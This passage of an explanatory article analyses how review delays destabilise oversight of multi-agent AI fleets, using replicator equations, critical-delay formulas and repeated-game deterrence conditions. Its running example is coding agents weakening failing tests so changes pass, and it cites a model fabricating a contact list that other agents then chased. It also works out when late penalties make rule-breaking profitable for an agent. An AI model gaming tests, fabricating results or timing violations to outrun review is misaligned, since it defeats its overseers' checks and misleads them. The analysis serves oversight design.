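# How delayed oversight and review affect the stability of multi-agent AI systems

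## How oversight works as a feedback loop and where delay enters

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that can affect what each other does or knows. Most of the agents discussed here are large language models inside software that lets them plan a step, carry it out with a tool, look at the outcome and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent this way. Much of the theory uses far simpler agents, which are simulated players with a strategy and perhaps a small table of numbers. In both cases, a person or a program watches the agents and corrects, punishes or stops them after a delay. The delay matters for single mistakes, but it can also affect whether rule-breaking across the whole population settles down, swings up and down, or spreads over time.

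The oversight loop is a cycle in which agents act, an overseer observes and responds, and the agents change what they do. For example, a software company might run 300 coding agents on one codebase. The company has a norm, a rule it expects every agent to follow, that no agent may get its change accepted by weakening a test that the change fails. Human and AI reviewers check the changes. When they find a violation, they undo the change and temporarily cut the agent's permissions. This loss of permissions is a sanction, a penalty that the overseer imposes on an agent for breaking a rule or failing to cooperate. The agents may or may not behave differently in the next round of changes.

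The company is invented, but fleets of that size exist. In July 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described a system of hundreds of agents building software together. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin puts its peak rate at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per second and writes that code review and similar practices work "at human tempo". At that peak rate, the agents would make 300,000 commits during a five-minute review. An earlier Cursor experiment included an "integrator" agent for quality control, but Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

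### The parts of the delay

Delay, or lag, is the time between an agent's act and when the overseer's response to it takes effect. It is the total time spent detecting the act, waiting in a queue, deciding on a response and enforcing it. The agents then need more time to adjust before the loop closes.

Detection can be very quick when AI does the reviewing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The median time to a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the reviewing product came from a different company or team than the one that wrote the code, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both. But the researchers could recognise an AI review on only 8.8% of the pull requests. A first review may also miss the violation, so these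 times are closer to a lower bound on detection time than a measure of it.

Published data make it hard to separate the time a change waits for a reviewer from the time the reviewer spends on it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in a curated set were merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports a median review time of 3.92 hours for security-related agent changes and 0.11 hours for the rest. The mean for the security changes was 97 hours, so a minority were very slow. Some of that time went on discussion and correction. A company could separate waiting time from review time by tracking both the age of its approval queue and how long reviewers spend on each item, as Reid and colleagues suggest. Waiting probably accounts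 for most of the delay in a large fleet, because the fleet generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026).

Enforcement delay is the time between a decision and its effect. Undoing a change may take seconds, but stopping an agent can take longer than it appears to. Reid and colleagues describe how an operator can shut down a supervisor agent while the sub-agents it launched keep running, so most of the work continues.

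How long adjustment takes depends on what kind of agent is on the other end.

- **Fixed agents** do not change at all. In a simulation by Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, they draw their actions from the same probabilities whatever the overseer does. Review can undo their bad changes without making the next one any better.
- **Agents that react within a task** respond to what they currently read or observe, such as a reviewer's comment. A reactive agent, in the strict sense, responds only to the current signal and keeps no memory of past punishment. Many language-model agents do keep notes. In Cursor's system the model's weights stay frozen, but the agents maintain a shared guide that the software loads into every new agent, so a lesson reaches the fleet as new agents start.
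- **Retrained agents** change when a developer updates the model itself, so the adjustment waits for the next training run. Here the reviewers' own habits can leak into the agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if tired reviewers approve quickly and the developer counts approvals as success, training will favour work that is easy to wave through. This is a proposed mechanism and not a measured one.

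The same model can adjust to a comment within minutes, through shared notes within a day, and again at the next version. Simulations usually include only one of these speeds, so it is useful to check which.

### Three delays that studies often mix

Suppose the company tightens review this week because last week's dashboard showed many weakened tests. It is acting on a stale signal, an observation of the population that is already out of date. Itkin models exactly this with 240 simulated agents. The overseer condenses their behaviour into one alarm figure A, and the probability of punishing agent *i* at time *t* is

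p_i(t) = u · σ(k(A(t − Δ) − A_c)) · d_i

where Δ is the delay, A_c is the alarm level at which the overseer starts to crack down, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The symbol k is the sharpness, or how abruptly the overseer switches from tolerating to punishing as violations rise; u is the overall force of enforcement and d_i is how visible the agent is. The cost lands at once, and only on agents that misbehave now. Only the information that sets the odds is old.

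A late penalty works differently because it is tied to a particular past act. In the simulations in *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022), the punisher pays the cost of punishing and sets the size of the fine as soon as it spots an offender, but the offender pays the fine some rounds later. In the software company, this would be an agent losing its permissions on Friday for something it did on Monday.

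The remaining case does not require punishment. An agent makes a false claim, and other agents use it before a verifier (an agent that checks other agents' claims and sends corrections) replies. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models this as a network of agents that drift toward their neighbours' beliefs while a correction based on old beliefs pulls them toward the truth. Reid and colleagues describe a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. Another agent then created an empty file with a matching name, and agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. Faster correction alone might not have been enough, since the agents kept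 searching after being corrected, but a correction sent before the file was created would not have had to compete with that apparent proof.

These delays have different effects when an agent stops breaking the rule. Under a stale signal, the agent is immediately safe from penalties, even while the alarm is high. Under a late penalty, it will still be fined for what it did last week. A false claim keeps damaging other agents' work whatever the agent that made it does next. A result about one of these delays therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the others. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) sets out the classification used in control engineering, which divides delays into observation, action and communication delays. It overlaps with the one used here, but it sorts delays by where they occur in the system rather than by who bears which consequences.

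### Gain, lag and overshoot

A small calculation shows why lateness can do more than slow a correction down. Let the error be the gap between how often the 300 agents weaken tests and how often the company will tolerate it, scaled so that the gap starts at 1. A negative error means the agents have become too timid and leave alone tests that do need changing. (Something like this happens: Lin reports that agents had learned, from codebases with humans in the loop, not to touch core code even when it needed to change.)

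Gain is how strongly the overseer corrects for each unit of observed error. With a gain of 0.5, the overseer removes half of the error it observes in each round:

new error = current error − 0.5 × observed error

The observed error is the current one when there is no lag, and the one from five rounds earlier when the lag is five rounds. The table uses an error of 1 for every round before its first.

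| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lag of five rounds | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.25 |

The lagged overseer has solved the problem by round 2, but its figures still predate the first correction, so it takes off another half each round through round 6. The step to round 7 is the first to use a figure that reflects any correction. By then the agents are far too cautious, and the overseer will then relax its control for too long. The error climbs to about 4.6 at round 17 and drops to about −9.5 at round 27, with each swing roughly twice the size of the one before.

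A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Zero error is stable in the first row and unstable in the second, although the gain is the same in both. With a gain of 0.25 and the same lag as in the second row, the error overshoots to about −0.88, rises to 0.73 and gradually dies away. Itkin gives the exact stability boundary for this recurrence. At a lag of five rounds, the boundary is a gain of about 0.28, while a gain of 0.5 is stable up to a lag of two rounds.

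The arithmetic is simplified. A share of changes must stay between zero and one, so real swings would hit a limit, and real agents may not respond in proportion to the correction. A stable system can also behave badly. For example, a fleet of agents is stable if it weakens every test and always drifts back to doing so after a correction.

### Two games about cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is one of two games that research on sanctions relies on. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Two coding agents face a similar choice if each can skip its slow tests and leave the other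 to deal with the breakage.

The public goods game extends the problem from pairs to groups. In *Decelerated invasion and waning moon patterns in public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013), cooperators pay 1 into a common pool each round and defectors pay nothing. The standard rules multiply the pool by some factor and share it equally among all members, including defectors. In a group of five with a factor of 3, each member gains a net 2 if everyone contributes. If one stops, that member gains 2.4 and the others 1.4. A certain and immediate fine of more than 0.4 would remove the incentive to defect. But someone has to impose the fine, and in *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), players who punish defectors pay a cost themselves.

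Language models may not respond to such fines as people do. Human players raise their final-round contributions by about twelve tokens of play money once they can punish one another. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), contributions by language-model agents instead fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on the model. The punishment stage came directly after each round's contributions, so delay can't explain why punishment failed to raise them. Language models can also cooperate without punishing one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the members of one group all contributed their full 20 tokens and used the sanctioning stage only to give rewards. Findings about late fines among simulated players need further testing before anyone applies them to deployed agents.

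### Checking before or after the act

A pre-action gate is a check that an action must pass before it happens, while a post-action review comes after the action has taken effect. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controls on working agents, uses both, along with a monitor that can interrupt an action midway and a router that passes flagged cases to a human. Its post-action check "cannot prevent the just-completed action" but can block the next one. Post-action review may still be the only option for some companies, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of one whose outside agent service supplies logs but no way to intercept an action. For companies that can choose, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) recommends a check before execution when the event is visible in advance, the rule is clear enough to apply, the interruption is tolerable and a later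 review would come too late.

A gate puts the delay before the action, so the agent waits and nothing changes until the review is done. In Besanson's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a human, and the system refuses it if nobody answers. Code review is a gate only if it happens before the change joins the main codebase, and some agent changes are never reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell steadily over the period it studied, but stayed above the share for human pull requests. Gates don't prevent stale signals either. If a company sets this week's strictness from last week's violations, the loop still has a week's lag, even when every change is checked.

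### Four views of what delay does

Researchers disagree about the main effect of delay in these loops. Some say it causes oscillation, because the overseer keeps correcting behaviour that has already changed, and above some critical delay the swings no longer die out. Others say the harm comes through incentives, since an agent that gains now and is penalised later may find breaking the rule worthwhile. A third group holds that delay can be harmless or even helpful, because some systems stay stable at any lag and a slower response can hold back defectors or keep an overseer from reacting to noise. A fourth group focuses less on the loop's long-run behaviour than on exposure, the number of actions or the amount of harm that occurs between a violation and when someone stops it, which can grow quickly while cases wait in a queue.

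## The view that late correction causes oscillation

Itkin argues that a slow overseer is enough to make a fleet of agents swing between carelessness and excessive caution, even without an attack, a faulty model update or a group of colluding agents. In his mathematical model, every agent reacts to incentives in the same way, the payoffs never change, and the overseer always responds to a given reported level of rule-breaking with the same severity. Rule-breaking settles at a constant level when there is no delay, but above a certain delay, even a tiny disturbance grows into a regular cycle.

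The arithmetic in the previous section assumed that agents respond to each correction in proportion to its size. In Itkin's model, agents instead break the rule exactly when doing so benefits them, so the overseer can influence them only by changing their incentives.

### The replicator equation

The model builds on the replicator equation, which describes how a strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than the alternative. For two strategies, Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, give it in a form equivalent to

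x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t)) × (payoff of breaking the rule − payoff of following it)

where x is the share of agents that break the rule and x′ is how fast that share changes.

The factor x(1 − x) comes from imitation. Suppose each agent occasionally compares itself with another picked at random, and tends to copy it if the other has a higher payoff. The mix of behaviours can change only when a rule-breaker meets a rule-follower, and such meetings happen in proportion to x(1 − x). Change is therefore slow when nearly all agents behave alike and fastest when the population is evenly split. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) derives the equation from a copying process of this kind, assuming a large population and payoff differences that only slightly affect who copies whom.

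The equation comes from biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that "evolution" in these models can also be cultural. In a coding fleet, the equation could describe a shared guide that passes on whichever habits got changes accepted, or an operator who keeps cloning the most productive agents. It fits less well if the agents plan ahead or remember past punishments, and it doesn't fit at all if they never change.

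### A population under late punishment

In Itkin's version, a is the advantage of breaking the rule before any punishment, C is the cost of a punishment to the agent, and p is the probability that the overseer punishes a rule-breaker. The overseer sets p from a figure that is Δ out of date:

x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))]

The bracket is what an agent currently gains, on average, by breaking the rule. The response p is the S-shaped curve from the previous section,

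p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x_c)))

where k is the sharpness, as before, and x_c is the share of rule-breakers at which the overseer punishes half of them.

The population stops changing if nobody breaks the rule, if everybody does, or if the bracket is zero. The last case gives the mixed equilibrium x*, where

p(x*) = a/C

If breaking the rule gains an agent a = 2 and a punishment takes away C = 7, the agent is indifferent between breaking and following the rule when the overseer punishes two violations in seven. The overseer punishes at this rate when the share of rule-breakers is x* = x_c + (1/k)·ln(a/(C − a)). A mixed equilibrium exists only if the overseer punishes less often than a/C when nobody breaks the rule and more often than a/C when everybody does.

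Now suppose that there is no delay and the share of rule-breakers rises slightly above x*. Punishment becomes more likely, breaking the rule stops paying, and the share falls back. To see how fast, write x as x* + u, where u is a small deviation. The punishment probability changes by about p′(x*)·u, where p′(x*) is the slope of the curve at the equilibrium. The bracket, which was zero, becomes −C·p′(x*)·u. Multiplying by x*(1 − x*) gives

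u′(t) = −b·u(t), with b = C·x*(1 − x*)·p′(x*)

Since b is positive, the deviation shrinks exponentially and the equilibrium is stable. Here b corresponds to the gain in the round-by-round example, except that it combines how strongly the overseer responds with how readily the agents change.

### The critical delay

With a delay, the only thing that changes in the last equation is the date of the deviation that drives the correction:

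u′(t) = −b·u(t − Δ)

The critical delay is the one at which a swing neither grows nor dies away. Such a swing can be written as u(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets its speed and a full cycle takes 2π/ω. The left side of the equation is then −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side is −b·cos(ωt − ωΔ). A cosine shifted by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match at every moment if ωΔ = π/2 and ω = b. Hence

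Δc = π/(2b)

Itkin proves that small disturbances die out when the delay is shorter than Δc and begin to grow as it passes Δc. This change from a steady state to a regular oscillation is called a Hopf bifurcation. The formula is well supported, because Ben-Khalifa and colleagues had already derived it for a population in which ordinary payoffs, rather than punishments, arrive after a fixed delay.

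At the critical delay, a full cycle takes 2π/b, which is four times the delay, so the overseer's figures are always a quarter of a cycle old. When rule-breaking peaks, those figures show the share passing through equilibrium on its way up. The overseer therefore punishes at the equilibrium rate, and for a moment the share neither rises nor falls. A quarter of a cycle later, the share is back at equilibrium, but the overseer is reacting to the peak. Its heavy punishment pushes the share well below equilibrium, and the same process happens in reverse.

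An operator can use this to check whether delay is causing an oscillation. If a fleet's overseer works from week-old figures and that delay is just above the critical value, a cycle should last about four weeks. A very different period would point to another cause, such as a release schedule. The four-to-one ratio is only approximate when the delay is further above the critical value or when agents update in rounds. In the round-by-round example with a lag of five, the extremes at rounds 17 and 27 imply a full cycle of about twenty rounds.

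Swings can also appear at delays well below the critical one. In the equation for u, solutions start to oscillate around the equilibrium once b × Δ exceeds 1/e (about 0.37), but instability begins only at π/2 (about 1.57). Between these values, a disturbance causes several swings that gradually fade. One or two overshoots in rule-breaking after a crackdown are therefore weak evidence that a fleet is unstable. Whether each swing is smaller than the last is a better indicator.

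### How large the swings become

Itkin also proves that the bifurcation is supercritical for every sigmoid response that has a mixed equilibrium. The cycle is therefore stable, and its size grows smoothly from zero as the delay passes Δc. He checked the sign of the relevant formula on a grid of 54,000 parameter combinations, leaving out those without a mixed equilibrium.

Itkin's result is useful because the swings start small, not because they are bounded, as a share of agents always is. In a supercritical bifurcation, the operator gets some warning and can undo the problem by shortening the delay. If the bifurcation were subcritical, the fleet could jump straight to large swings, which could persist even after the operator brought the delay slightly below the threshold.

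The warning may be brief because, for a fixed delay, Ben-Khalifa and colleagues find that the size of the cycle grows with the square root of the delay beyond the threshold. The swings therefore widen fastest just above the threshold. The smooth start also doesn't show how the system behaves at delays far above it. In Itkin's numerical runs at 1.5 times the threshold, the sharper overseers produced cycles in which nearly all agents broke the rule and then almost none did.

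It is not obvious that such cycles do much harm. In Itkin's equation, the average punishment rate over a full cycle is still a/C, the same as without the cycle, because the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-followers ends where it began. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game*, studied users of a shared resource and found that average cooperation and average resources during the oscillation matched their steady values at shorter delays. An operator who looks only at quarterly averages could miss a four-week cycle. The cycle does extra harm if harm rises faster than the number of violations. For example, two weakened tests that cover the same function may let through a fault that either test would have caught at full strength. Yan and colleagues also warn that large swings are dangerous in small, noisy systems.

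### Sharpness, punishment and the speed of copying

For the sigmoid, the slope at equilibrium is p′(x*) = k·(a/C)·(1 − a/C). Itkin's main numerical example uses a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and a threshold of 0.72. The calculation then runs:

- a/C = 2/7 ≈ 0.286
- x* = 0.72 + ln(2/5)/10 ≈ 0.72 − 0.092 ≈ 0.63
- p′(x*) = 10 × 0.286 × 0.714 ≈ 2.04
- b = 7 × 0.63 × 0.37 × 2.04 ≈ 3.34 (using unrounded values)
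- Δc = 1.571/3.34 ≈ 0.47

Itkin solved the full equation numerically with delays from zero to four times this value, and the oscillation began where the formula predicts. The first row below is that example, and the others come from the same formulas with one parameter changed.

| Sharpness k | Punishment C | Equilibrium share of rule-breakers | b | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.63 | 3.34 | 0.47 |
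| 5 | 7 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.67 | 6.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.54 | 4.26 | 0.37 |

Halving the sharpness, k, nearly doubles the delay that the population can tolerate. In this example it also reduces rule-breaking, because an overseer with a lower k responds more gradually and starts punishing at shares well below the threshold, where this equilibrium lies. If the advantage of breaking the rule were more than half the loss from a punishment, the equilibrium would lie above the threshold and a lower k would increase rule-breaking.

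The overseers in the second and fourth rows produce almost the same level of rule-breaking. One responds more gradually, while the other keeps its abrupt response and doubles the punishment. The gradual overseer can tolerate a delay about 2.4 times as long. So two fleets with the same violation rate today could react very differently if the review queue backed up.

These delays are in the model's units of time, which depend on how quickly agents copy successful behavior. With a = 2 and no punishment, the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-followers doubles every 0.35 units. If it doubled every week in a real fleet, the critical delay would be about nine and a half days at k = 10 and 18 days at k = 5. If agents copied one another ten times as fast, the critical delays would fall to about one day and two days, respectively. Quetti and colleagues derive the same inverse relation between the speed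 of copying and the critical delay. The critical delay in hours therefore varies between fleets, and a review time that worked when agents learned only from new model versions may be too long once they share notes.

The figure of nine and a half days is illustrative, because Itkin chose representative parameter values and did not estimate them from deployed agents. He calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast". The equation also treats adjustment as continuous. When he used discrete steps instead, the range of stable delays shrank as the steps grew. The earlier example with a lag of five rounds is consistent with this, since the continuous formula would allow a gain of up to 0.31, while the exact limit for discrete rounds is about 0.28. His simulation of 240 individual agents adds other complications, including memory, which a later section discusses.

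### The same mechanism in other games

Researchers have found these cycles in evolutionary games since at least the 1990s, mostly without any overseer, which makes it less likely that the cycles result from the particular assumptions of one model of punishment. *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* (Iijima, 2011) cites a 1997 paper by Tao and Wang as an early result in which large delays led to instability. In 2004, Alboszta and Miękisz published a model in which players imitate the strategy that earned more some time ago. According to *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (2024), the mixed equilibrium in that model is stable as long as the delay is small. Wesson and Rand found Hopf bifurcations with three strategies as well, in *Hopf Bifurcations in Delayed Rock–Paper–Scissors Replicator Dynamics* (2016).

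The model by Quetti and colleagues is closer to the problem of oversight, because the incentives themselves respond late. Agents play a mixture of two games, and the weight on the second game is the share of cooperators at an earlier time. In one example, the first game rewards cooperation and the second is a prisoner's dilemma, so widespread cooperation makes defecting more attractive after a delay. Without the delay, the population settles at about 44% cooperators. The critical delay, above which oscillations persist, is about 3.43 in this example and about 4.2 for another pair of games. Simulations of agents copying one another agreed with the first figure, with the population fluctuating around the equilibrium at shorter delays and continuing to oscillate at longer ones.

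In Yan and colleagues' model, users harvest a shared resource, cooperators put part of their harvest back, and an institution catches some of the defectors and fines them. The institution punishes without any lag, but the returned share benefits the resource only after a delay. In one example, the critical delay is about 58.3. At a delay of 50, the population settles on a mixture of cooperators and defectors, while at 59, both cooperation and the resource keep oscillating. Prompt punishment therefore doesn't prevent oscillation if another part of the loop is slow.

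These results make it unlikely that the mechanism is an artifact of Itkin's sigmoid. However, they share a mathematical framework, and most assume very large populations in which any agent can meet any other. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence that the mathematics is right than that deployed agents behave this way.

### When delay cannot destabilise

The main objection comes from the same literature. Itkin cites a 2012 paper by Iijima, *On delayed discrete evolutionary dynamics*, which found a class of round-by-round models in which the mixed equilibrium stays stable at any delay. Delay alone therefore isn't enough to cause oscillation, and any claim that delay causes oscillation needs to specify the kind of loop.

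Much of the difference comes down to how a population responds to its current state and how it responds to its past state. Near an equilibrium, Quetti and colleagues write the deviation as

u′(t) = α·u(t) + γ·u(t − τ)

where α measures the immediate effect of a deviation, γ measures its delayed effect, and τ is the delay. A Hopf bifurcation is possible only if γ² is greater than α², which means that the delayed effect must be stronger than the immediate one. In the example with a critical delay of 3.43, α is about 0.03 and γ about −0.44, so nearly all the stabilising force arrives late. If α is instead negative and at least as large as γ in size, the immediate effect always damps the swings and no delay can sustain them.

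In Itkin's equation, α is zero. The advantage a and the punishment C are constants, and the punishment probability depends only on old figures, so the current number of rule-breakers has no effect on anyone's incentives. This simplifies the derivation but removes anything that could damp the swings. A real fleet might have some immediate damping, for example if a shortcut loses its value as soon as many agents take it. It might also have immediate amplification, if agents find a violation easier once they see others commit it.

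The overseer can also supply damping by setting punishment from a weighted average of current and old figures. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues studied a population in which each payoff is either immediate or late, and found that the equilibrium is stable at any delay if at most half of the payoffs are late. Their formula also applies to this kind of overseer. With Itkin's main numbers, giving the current figure a weight of one quarter raises the critical delay from 0.47 to 0.81, nearly as much as halving the sharpness does. With a weight of one half, the equilibrium is stable at any delay. This assumes that the current figure measures the same thing as the old one. If quick automated checks miss most of the violations that a slower audit finds, the current figure will provide much less damping than its weight suggests.

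What exactly is late also makes a difference. Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation*, distinguish social delay, in which agents act now on old information, from biological delay, in which today's newcomers descend from agents that played in the past. Their snowdrift game shows the contrast. Two people are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather let the other shovel but would shovel alone if necessary. With their payoffs, half the population cooperates at equilibrium. Under social delay their equations reduce to

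u′(t) = −0.5·u(t − τ)

and the equilibrium becomes unstable above a delay of about 3.14. Under biological delay they reduce to

u′(t) = −1.5·u(t) + 1·u(t − τ)

The immediate effect is now the stronger one, so the equilibrium is stable at any delay. Newcomers replace part of the present population regardless of its makeup, which steadily shrinks the current deviation from equilibrium. *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021) also cites an earlier model of this kind that has no oscillations at any delay.

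A fleet of agents could have both social and biological delay. An agent that breaks the rule today because last month's low violation count has made the overseer lenient is responding to social delay. Replacing agents with models trained on last month's successful work is closer to biological delay, since both the mixture of behaviours and their payoffs date from last month. A fleet with only this second kind of delay would learn slowly, but that wouldn't by itself make it oscillate. *Evolutionary games with two species and delayed reciprocity* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effect of delay also depended on where it occurred in a model of two interacting populations. Delay within a population led to oscillation, while delay only between the populations changed how long they took to settle.

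Stability also depends on how much the delays vary. The critical delay π/(2b) applies when every response is late by the same amount. If delays are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Ben-Khalifa and colleagues' results imply that the equilibrium can stay stable with an average delay about 57% longer. If delays follow an exponential distribution, where longer delays are increasingly rare, the equilibrium is stable at any average delay. The review times for agents' code described earlier were also heavily skewed towards short waits. A dashboard that counts violations as each review finishes would therefore mix fresh and old reports, and would probably be safer than a report that always arrives one week late, even if the average age of the information were the same.

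Results on how often delay occurs are similar. Iijima's 2011 paper studies games in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of what others choose, and players usually pick the better option. A small probability of delayed information can stabilise the equilibrium in these games, while a large probability can destabilise it.

Some populations have no feedback loop that a delay could destabilize. In Yan and colleagues' model, delay has no lasting effect if cooperators return a fixed amount to the resource, because each user compares a fixed cost with a fixed expected fine, regardless of the state of the resource. If cooperators instead return a share of their harvest, the cost of cooperating depends on the resource, which depends on past cooperation, so oscillation becomes possible.

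Other models have no mixed equilibrium for delay to destabilise. In Mittal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over completely unless some agents switch strategy at random (mutation). Mutation keeps some cooperators in the population, which creates a mixed state that delay might destabilise. Effective punishment can also remove the mixed state by making everyone cooperate. In Yan and colleagues' model, this happens at any delay when the expected fine is large enough and the resource grows fast enough.

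The cycles in Itkin's equation can be avoided in a similar way. With a = 2 and C = 7, an overseer that always punishes at least 30% of violations, even when its figures show almost none, makes rule-breaking unprofitable, so it dies out however old the figures are. The cycles require an overseer that enforces less when violations seem rare. Many overseers will be tempted to do this, because searching for violations in a fleet that seems well behaved takes reviewers away from other work.

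In most of these models, delay affects whether the population settles but not the level at which it would settle. In Itkin's equation, the equilibrium share of rule-breakers is the same whether the overseer is slow or fast. *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* finds that the equilibrium itself moves when the delay depends on the strategy. Agents that benefit from a violation immediately but are penalized later face a related kind of unequal delay. Itkin cites a 2023 paper by Wettergren in which different delays on costs and benefits made a population lose stability and then regain it as the delay grew.

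## The view that late punishment makes rule-breaking pay

An agent that breaks a rule benefits until the overseer responds, so a slower response makes the violation worth more. In the software company, a coding agent that weakens tests gets its changes accepted sooner than one that repairs the code. The agent gains little if the company cuts its permissions within an hour. If the company takes a month, the agent gets a month of easy acceptances, which may outweigh the later loss of its permissions.

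This argument applies even to a single agent, as long as it weighs later losses against present gains. Unlike the oscillation argument, it doesn't depend on a stale signal or on agents copying one another. The overseer may know exactly who did what and still fail to deter anyone because the penalty comes too late.

### The deterrence condition

The repeated prisoner's dilemma can be used to calculate how late a punishment can come and still deter defection. The payoffs per round are the same as earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player that defects against a cooperator, which gets 0. Suppose one player responds to any defection by defecting forever, but only after cooperating for L more rounds. The other player has a discount factor d, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With d = 0.9, a point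 in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point two rounds away is worth 0.81.

A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

A player who starts defecting gets 5 in that round and in the L rounds that follow, and 1 in every round after that:

[5(1 − d^(L+1)) + d^(L+1)]/(1 − d)

Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^(L+1), or

d^(L+1) ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

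The left side is the share of the player's total concern for present and future points that falls on rounds after the response. Defecting gains the player 2 points a round before the response and loses 2 points a round after it, so the response deters defection only if at least half of that concern falls on the later rounds.

With d = 0.9, punishment deters defection only if the lag is five rounds or less. Cooperation is worth 30 points, while defection is worth 28.7 with a lag of five rounds and 30.9 with a lag of six. With d = 0.99, the longest lag that still deters defection is 67 rounds.

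*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) proves the same condition, with a one-round lag, for reinforcement learners, which learn from the rewards their actions bring. With these payoffs, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 without a lag to about 0.71 with one. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the condition for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market until the rival reacts, so both keep the high price only if they are patient enough given the length of that delay. The report also describes how the United States deliberately delayed retaliation between bidders by buying vaccines in bulk. This made auctions rarer, so a bidder who undercut the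 others faced retaliation only in the distant future.

Few overseers punish forever. Under tit-for-tat, which answers each defection with one round of defection, the violator gains 2 points now and loses 3 later, when it cooperates and the other player defects. The condition becomes d^(L+1) ≥ 2/3, so the tolerable lag is shorter than under permanent punishment.

| Discount factor d | Longest lag, permanent response | Longest lag, tit-for-tat response |
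|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 0.95 | 12 rounds | 6 rounds |
| 0.99 | 67 rounds | 39 rounds |

If an agent discounts by action, the length of these lags in hours depends on how often it acts. For an agent that makes a change every ten minutes, a two-hour review lasts 12 rounds, which is too slow to deter it if d = 0.9 but easily fast enough if d = 0.99. If the agent discounts by the clock instead, acting more often does not change the limit in hours.

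### What the condition assumes

The condition assumes that the overseer catches and punishes every violation. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that retaliation deters only if those who threaten it have an interest in carrying it out. A company may not want to suspend a productive agent for something it did last month, and an agent that expects leniency has less reason to follow the rules.

It also assumes that the violator keeps its gains. If the company can undo the weakened tests and discount the work that relied on them, the temptation is smaller. The form of the penalty matters too. Suppose the overseer catches a violation with probability q and charges a single fine F after L rounds. A violation that gains g is then unprofitable if

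q · d^L · F ≥ g

With d = 0.9, a fine that arrives five rounds late has to be about 1.7 times as large as an immediate one, and a fine that arrives 20 rounds late about 8.2 times as large. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a delay, but only until the overseer reaches the largest penalty it can impose, such as removing all of an agent's permissions.

The game must also have no known last round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so if both players know which round that is, each has a reason to defect there, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) studies a prisoner's dilemma played at many locations, where an alarm about a defection takes time to spread through a network. The longer the alarm takes, the fewer games remain in which to punish, until cooperation becomes impossible.

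An uncertain future has a milder effect. If an operator replaces an agent with probability 5% after each round, an agent with d = 0.99 that cares only about its own payoffs should behave as if d were about 0.94. The longest tolerable lag under a permanent response then falls from 67 rounds to ten. Many coding agents exist for only one task, and a later penalty can't deter them unless it affects something they care about beyond that task.

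### Late fines in simulations and among people

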